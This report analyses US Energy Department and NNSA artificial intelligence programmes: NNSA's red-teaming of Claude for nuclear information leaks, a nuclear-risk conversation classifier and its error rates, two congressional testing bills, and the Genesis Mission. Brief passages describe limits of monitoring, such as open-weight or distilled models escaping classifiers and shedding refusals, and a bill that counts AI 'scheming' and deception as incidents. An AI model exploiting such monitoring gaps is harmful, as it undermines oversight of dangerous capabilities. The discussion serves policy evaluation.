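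NNSA's best-known testing of AI for nuclear risk has been with Anthropic. It began in April 2024 with red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a system fail or produce dangerous material. The specialists worked in a top-secret environment, and Amazon Web Services helped Anthropic prepare Claude for government use. A pilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic did not disclose what the specialists found.

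The partners then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and potentially dangerous ones. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic without revealing classified details. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, so it did not have to hand over users' conversations. NNSA checked whether the results matched the intended labels, and Anthropic used NNSA's comments to improve the classifier.

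In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous, whereas almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless prompts could still label all 80 correctly by chance.

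When dangerous conversations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged conversations are harmless. Suppose the classifier screens 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects, of which 100 are dangerous. If it catches about 95 of the dangerous ones and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. It flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which another tool identified as harmless by reviewing flagged conversations in groups. It also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in practice but published no detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic. The artificial test is good evidence that NNSA can share useful knowledge without revealing secrets,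 but weaker evidence of how many real attempts the classifier would catch.

Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But a company can use such a classifier only on traffic it can see. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring, and OpenAI likewise can't monitor a copy of its model inside a closed network. On Venado, though, the users are cleared staff and the laboratory can do its own checks.

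NNSA is also trying to make its own testing more systematic. For FY2027, the Department of Energy requested money to continue the nonproliferation office's AI threat assessments, part of the Nuclear Threat Science subprogramme. The work would use a "comprehensive, scalable, and repeatable" framework and also cover threats to information security. Repeatability matters because companies replace their models every few months, and a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reveals little about its successors. The request lists $52.4m for all AI work in the nonproliferation account, with no separate figure for these assessments.

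The laboratories use products from the companies they help to test, and a laboratory that depends on a product may be reluctant to report a serious problem with it. Los Alamos relied on OpenAI's models while developing biology evaluations with the company, and Livermore expanded its use of Claude while NNSA was working with Anthropic. But familiarity with a model may well help specialists find its weaknesses. There is no public evidence that any laboratory has held back from reporting a problem, though outsiders cannot check because the most important results are secret.

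Voluntary testing also depends on good relations between companies and the government. NNSA has not made clear whether its work with Anthropic continued after the February 2026 order. Some government testing of Anthropic's models did continue, since a US official told the Associated Press in June that one of them had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems.

By then, Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, has a key role in this vetting. The agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

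### Two bills on government testing

Two bills in Congress would give DOE a formal seven-year role in testing commercial models. The House bill, H.R. 9965, is called the AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act, or ATOMIC Act. It would give NNSA a programme for nuclear risks only. The Senate bill, S. 2938, would set up a programme for AI risks in general and is much tougher on companies.

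| | H.R. 9965 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 27 July 2026 | 29 September 2025 |
| Lead sponsors | Celeste Maloy (Republican), Sara Jacobs (Democrat) | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) |
| Responsible agency | NNSA | DOE, with no branch named |
| Risks | Nuclear | General, including loss of control |
| Reports to Congress | First within a year, then yearly | Oversight plan within 360 days, then yearly updates |
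| Committee | House Science, Space and Technology | Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation |

The ATOMIC Act would use the national laboratories to test whether models reveal sensitive nuclear information, deceive their users or behave unpredictably when the stakes are high. *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) states that the act would apply to developers that had invested at least $2bn in AI over the previous five years. They would have to provide secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect their trade secrets.

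Deseret News (2026) reported that a developer could also qualify through the computing power it used for training. It gave the bill's threshold for advanced AI as 10^26 operations "per second", but laws of this kind normally count total operations in training, which is probably what was meant. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta would probably all qualify.

The bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" fairly broadly. The term includes help with illegally making or obtaining a nuclear weapon, the generation of secret weapons data, and loss of control over nuclear weapons, material or facilities. It also includes interference by a terrorist group or foreign adversary, and "scheming" by an AI system related to weapons or stockpiles. Some of these concern what a chatbot tells a user, while others would matter more if NNSA gave AI agents access to its own systems.

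S. 2938, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require developers to give the Secretary of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release an advanced model, including as open source, without taking part in DOE's testing programme, and violators would be fined at least $1m a day. DOE would run classified tests and advise Congress on how to regulate advanced AI, with nationalisation among the options if superintelligence seemed likely. Neither the sponsors' statement nor the Deseret News report on the ATOMIC Act describes a comparable ban or fine.

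The main argument for both bills is that Congress needs evidence before it writes rules. Maloy told Deseret News that supporters had approached her because they wanted to get AI regulation right and avoid too much of it. Another argument for the ATOMIC Act is that the laboratories already have nuclear expertise that companies cannot easily copy. A law would also make testing depend less on a company's relations with the administration. Jacobs cited the Three Mile Island accident in support of the bill, but that was a reactor failure and has little to do with how a chatbot might help someone build a weapon.

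Critics worry that mandatory testing would slow innovation. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, replied that the bill concerned research and was "not putting guardrails on" AI. That answer is reasonable for the ATOMIC Act if the act gives no power to block a release, but it would not work for S. 2938, which makes participation a condition of release. S. 2938 also carries a security risk, because government-held copies of several companies' weights would be a valuable target for foreign spies. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted the proposal with Trump's move away from his predecessor's focus on AI safety. The administration's later vetting order brings its policy closer to the proposal but keeps participation voluntary.

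Another objection is that the ATOMIC Act would miss smaller developers. Caprio argued that testing the largest companies would in effect cover others, because many smaller models are trained on the answers of larger ones. He gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Testing the larger model may be enough to assess capabilities, if the smaller model can provide no more information about nuclear weapons. It does not show whether the smaller model has the same safeguards, because a developer can train a model on another model's answers without reproducing its refusals. The developer can then publish the weights. A US law would also be hard to enforce against a company that develops its models in China.

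Testing AI for nuclear risk under the ATOMIC Act fits easily within NNSA's mission. If DOE gave NNSA the general AI testing programme in S. 2938, tests unrelated to nuclear security could conflict with section 3117 unless Congress made an exception. The Office of Science or the proposed AI office could host that programme, but would still need NNSA's specialists for the tests of nuclear risk.

Neither bill has made much visible progress. BillTrack50 (2025) lists S. 2938 as in committee since the day it was introduced. Exchange Monitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported that H.R. 9965 was before the House Science Committee just as the August recess began. The American Institute of Physics tracker entry *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) records only its introduction and one co-sponsor. Both bills will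 lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

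## The Genesis Mission: joint work and competing claims to lead

DOE has twice tried to bring the AI work of its science and weapons laboratories into one national programme. The first attempt was Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST), announced in July 2024. *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presented it as a way to build trustworthy AI for scientific discovery, energy research and national security. All 17 DOE laboratories were to take part by preparing their data for AI, building more efficient supercomputers and training models.

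A Senate bill would have authorised $2.4bn a year for FASST for five years, according to Utility Dive. That yearly amount is about three times what DOE spent on AI in FY2025. *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (Dabbs, 2024) noted that FASST depended on Congress for funding. Congress did not pass the bill, and FASST ended after the Biden administration left office.

President Trump launched its successor, the Genesis Mission, by executive order on 24 November 2025. DOE aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the department to build an American Science and Security Platform that joins supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and laboratory equipment. It gave DOE 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. The Secretary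 must also report to the President every year on how far the laboratories are sharing computers, data and facilities, but DOE does not have to publish the report.

Bremer, the Livermore manager who had proposed a national security AI platform in 2025, described in February 2026 how the Genesis platform should work. AI agents would suggest a hypothesis or design, test it in simulations, and then prepare and run an experiment. The results would go back into the models, and the agents would plan the next round. DOE would deliver a basic version in FY2026. In FY2027, agents would repeat the cycle many times and steer themselves, and in FY2028 they would run whole facilities. Bremer's slides list the doubling of productivity under FY2028, years ahead of the public target. One entry for that year is marked "better define this", so the schedule was probably a draft.

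### Who directs the mission

The order makes the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, responsible for Genesis within DOE, while the President's science adviser coordinates other agencies. Wright chose Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science, as director. Gil has no authority over NNSA, so if he and its administrator, Brandon Williams, disagreed about time on an NNSA computer, for example, Wright would have to settle the dispute. The order does not change this arrangement or mention NNSA by name, and its nearest reference is to "production plants, and national security sites".

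The two branches work more closely at the technical level. Staff from the laboratories form five teams:

- The data team prepares scientific data from DOE and NNSA for use in AI.
- The infrastructure team connects computers, cloud services and research facilities.
- The models team supplies AI models and agents.
- The national challenges team applies them to problems that DOE has chosen.
- The partnerships team deals with companies, universities and other outside bodies.

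In February 2026, every team had at least one leader from an NNSA laboratory and one from an Office of Science laboratory. Of the 17 people Bremer listed in the technical leadership, nine came from the NNSA laboratories, six from Office of Science laboratories and two from Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to DOE's nuclear energy office. Brian Spears of Livermore is the technical director, and Rick Stevens of Argonne was his deputy. A science official directs Genesis, but staff from the weapons laboratories held just over half of the senior technical posts.

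DOE also chose problems that are part of NNSA's mission. Seven of the first 26 "challenges" concern nuclear weapons or national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Three are about threats from elsewhere: detecting a nuclear or radiological attack, tracing the origin of radioactive material, and spotting signs of proliferation in satellite images and other data. The other four concern the US arsenal. DOE wants AI to search old test records, some of them handwritten or on film, and to help schedule and steer experiments that use X-rays to film imploding mock weapon materials. It also wants AI to help with safety planning at hazardous sites and to speed up the handover from weapon designers to factories.

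### Keeping open and classified work apart

The order requires the platform to comply with "applicable classification" rules but lets the Department of Energy (DOE) decide how. DOE's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes a "single, coordinated" system but doesn't explain how DOE will separate the open and classified parts.

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* describes software that lets groups of AI agents work "on open and classified systems". The main component on the open side is the American Science Cloud, a shared environment that connects data, models and supercomputers at different laboratories. Oak Ridge leads it. Tourassi, who works there, described its role in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* as coordinating resources "on the open science side". The first funding round gave 342 organisations access,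 according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*.

NNSA has a separate cloud for classified work, developed with Amazon Web Services. It can handle Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons information, and connects NNSA's laboratories and factories, according to MeriTalk. NNSA also intends to use it for Genesis. Williams told FedScoop that while Gil was bringing industry into the science project, his own job was "to run the dark side of that".

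The branches will therefore most likely share software and install it separately on open and classified networks. Livermore programmers already do something similar when they write code on Tuolumne and copy it to El Capitan. Open models and data can move to the classified side fairly easily, but a model that NNSA has trained on secret data cannot simply move the other way. As a result, weapons scientists can use most of what open researchers produce under Genesis, while open researchers will see much less of NNSA's work.

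### Money and projects

DOE announced its first Genesis awards in December 2025. They totaled more than $320m and were meant to begin building the platform, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The money came from the July 2025 reconciliation law and other DOE funds.

In March 2026, the Office of Science and five of DOE's energy and clean-up offices invited proposals for research projects. The text of the call, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), does not list NNSA among the offices. About $293m was available, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Gil told Axios that more than 5,000 proposals came in, about two and a half times as many as for DOE's next largest call.

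The Department of Energy chose 278 projects on 22 July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Being chosen did not guarantee funding, since the department still had to negotiate each award and could withdraw.

| Laboratory | Branch | Projects led | Projects joined |
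|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | NNSA | 10 | 19 |
| Los Alamos | NNSA | 7 | 19 |
| Sandia | NNSA | 6 | 17 |
| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | 9 | 32 |

These counts all cover the July selection. DanvilleSanRamon's *Livermore lab leading 10 projects under AI-focused Genesis Mission* (2026) counts Livermore's ten among the 278, and the other three laboratories announced theirs in connection with the same Washington summit. Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

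The three NNSA laboratories together lead 23 projects, 8.3% of the total and 26% of those led by national laboratories. They average almost eight each, compared with about five for the 13 other laboratories taking part. The higher average is not especially surprising, because all three are large. The "joined" figures can't be added together, because two laboratories may have joined the same project.

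The NNSA laboratories may well have a smaller share of the money than of the projects. Most of the July awards were for Phase I, in which teams test an idea before competing for a larger Phase II award. In October, DOE announced six more Phase I projects, along with 12 Phase II projects that are together worth $159m. Institutions outside the NNSA laboratories, including MIT, Fermilab and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, lead at least nine of those 12, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is now the department's preferred term for AI. DOE puts the first-year total at 297 projects, one more than its two announcements add up to.

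None of the 23 project titles mentions warheads. Livermore's projects include designing proteins and analysing data from the Rubin Observatory, a new telescope in Chile. A Los Alamos team will work on water prediction. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others* describes projects on clouds, critical minerals and materials for fusion reactors. In these projects, staff at weapons laboratories do open research with money from DOE's civilian offices, so section 3117 should not be an obstacle.

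*DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, spoke of more than $5bn in federal commitments to the mission as a whole. DOE's first awards and the money for the March call total only about $613m. The rest may include new supercomputers, other agencies' programmes or spending in later years.

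Companies and other partners have promised more than $800m, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). Some of this is help in kind, including Microsoft's $60m, which consists of $40m in cloud computing and AI credits and $20m in engineering and other support. OpenAI's memorandum with DOE, signed in December 2025, set up a way to share information and discuss joint projects under Genesis but did not commit either side to a particular project.

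Genesis still depends on Congress, as FASST did. Gil said the mission will last only if Congress increases research funding and passes a bipartisan law establishing it (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). In November, he rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). The Office of Science is more exposed than NNSA to pressure to shift funds to Genesis, because section 3117 reserves NNSA's AI money for nuclear security.

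### NNSA's own track

NNSA began its own work under Genesis within a week of the order. On 1 December 2025, it asked AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks for ideas on "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". It wanted to know how to develop and run AI in classified environments, prepare data for training and structure partnerships, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA requests info on AI capabilities in national security* (2025). Replies were due by 23 January 2026.

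The main public result so far is Aires Tide, a test vehicle that NNSA (2026) announced on 24 June. The three NNSA laboratories and the Kansas City National Security Campus designed it with AI and simulations on Venado and El Capitan, and made it with 3D printing. In May, they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over an Army test range in Utah. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked on payload optimisation and simulations, according to its *AI at LLNL*.

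NNSA reported that Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. It did not publish the cost or development time, or name the vehicle it used for comparison. It is unclear how much of the saving came from AI rather than 3D printing, which can cut costs by itself. The two flights are good evidence that the laboratories can design and build a working vehicle this way. The savings may be much smaller for a weapon, because parts for a real warhead must pass a long series of checks that a proof of concept doesn't need.

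NNSA also called Aires Tide the "first tangible demonstration" of the Genesis platform, but both computers were NNSA machines on classified networks, and NNSA named no Office of Science laboratory among the participants. The project shows cooperation among NNSA's own sites, which have worked together for decades. It is weak evidence that the platform has connected NNSA with the Office of Science.

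In July, Gil said NNSA would combine shared AI infrastructure with research challenges specific to its mission, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026). This division of labour fits the evidence better than a single programme does, and it is compatible with section 3117. The branches can use the same software, commercial models and technical leaders while NNSA chooses its own problems and keeps its results.

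### Who leads?

Los Alamos, Livermore, Oak Ridge and DOE as a whole each have some claim to lead in AI, but the claims are about quite different things.

Los Alamos bases its claim on its work with AI companies. When Genesis began, the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, cited its "long standing industry partnerships" in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The laboratory was early to put a leading company's models on a classified supercomputer. It is harder to call it the first partner of AI companies in general, because NNSA's specialists began testing Anthropic's Claude in April 2024, before Los Alamos and OpenAI announced their first joint study. The laboratory's advantage has also shrunk, as Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other companies now work with DOE through Genesis. Having access to OpenAI's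 models also doesn't mean that Los Alamos can build such models itself.

Livermore bases its claim to lead on the speed of one computer, El Capitan, which is DOE's fastest. That speed matters a great deal for weapons simulation but not for open researchers, who can no longer use the machine.

Oak Ridge's Lux has a claim to be the first Genesis supercomputer, based on its purpose and timing rather than its speed. DOE and AMD announced it in October 2025 as a machine dedicated to AI for science, to be followed in 2028 by Discovery, the planned successor to Frontier. The timing fits imperfectly, because the announcement came about a month before Genesis existed.

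The department itself makes the largest claim. In slides published by Idaho National Laboratory, it puts its supercomputers at more than 4 zettaflops, or 4,000 exaflops, using about 230 megawatts. These are "low precision" operations, according to a footnote, but the slides don't give the number of bits or list the machines.

El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora together reached about 40 exaflops in the mixed-precision test, only 1% of DOE's figure of 4 zettaflops. DOE's figure is probably higher partly because it adds up theoretical peak speeds, which are always higher than measured ones, and counts calculations on numbers with as few as four or eight bits. That might explain a tenfold gap but hardly a hundredfold one, so most of DOE's total must come from newer AI machines, perhaps including some that DOE has ordered but not yet received. In October 2025, Nvidia expected two machines planned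 for Argonne, Solstice and Equinox, to provide a combined 2.2 zettaflops.

Because AI companies use similar chips, their power use allows a rough comparison with DOE. OpenAI put its computing capacity at about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, roughly eight times the power DOE reports for all its supercomputers. That figure is a year old and covers only one company. Epoch AI's estimate of the big cloud companies' share of AI computing also suggests that DOE trails industry. DOE probably has more AI computing capacity than any other part of the US government, but it does not have the most in the country.

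DOE's stronger claim is that it can provide the new scientific data that companies lack. Bremer argued that "DOE starts where industry stops". He said companies have the best reasoning models but need data from DOE's experiments and simulations. His argument is also an admission that Genesis relies on the companies for its most capable general models.

### Open science and weapons work

Tri-Valley CAREs, a group based near Livermore that monitors the laboratory, objects that open projects under Genesis may strengthen nuclear weapons work out of public view. Its *Project Genesis at LLNL* points out that about 89% of Livermore's FY2027 budget request is for nuclear weapons activities. Several of the laboratory's ten projects overlap with that work. Better methods for making fusion targets, for example, could help the National Ignition Facility, whose experiments support stockpile stewardship.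 Even basic research may improve the staff, models and computers that weapons designers rely on.

Bahrad Sokhansanj, a former Livermore researcher now at the Institute for Law and AI, told Scientific American that much of the science DOE wants to speed up has both civilian and military uses. He gave the example of particle accelerators, which can help show how particles behave inside a weapon. His point supports the group's argument, as does the ease of copying open software to classified networks. The argument is less convincing for projects such as the one on telescope data, which is linked to weapons mostly because it might involve the same people and computers. That has been true of the laboratory's open research for decades.

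Tri-Valley CAREs also worries that an AI tool could leave out a hazard when it summarises safety records, and that workers handling explosives or radioactive material may then not get the right protection. Pressure to run experiments faster could make such mistakes more likely. The group wants rules on when staff may not use AI, independent checks of its output and clear responsibility for errors. It also wants DOE and Livermore to publish each project's funding, location, contractors and links to classified programmes.

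DOE and Livermore don't appear to have answered the objection directly, and neither responded to Scientific American's request for comment on Genesis and nuclear weapons. Their general statements are mainly about safety. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, has said the laboratory is working to ensure that staff deploy AI tools "responsibly, securely and for meaningful mission impact". When he announced Aires Tide, Williams said NNSA was keeping "human judgment firmly at the center". Tri-Valley CAREs acknowledges that DOE and Livermore accept the need for human oversight and careful validation, but it wants specific rules.

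The request for disclosure is harder to dismiss. DOE openly lists weapons work among its Genesis challenges, but it did not publish a total for the July awards, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*. Livermore has not disclosed the funding for each of its projects. DOE could release the budgets and locations of the unclassified projects without revealing how NNSA later uses the results.
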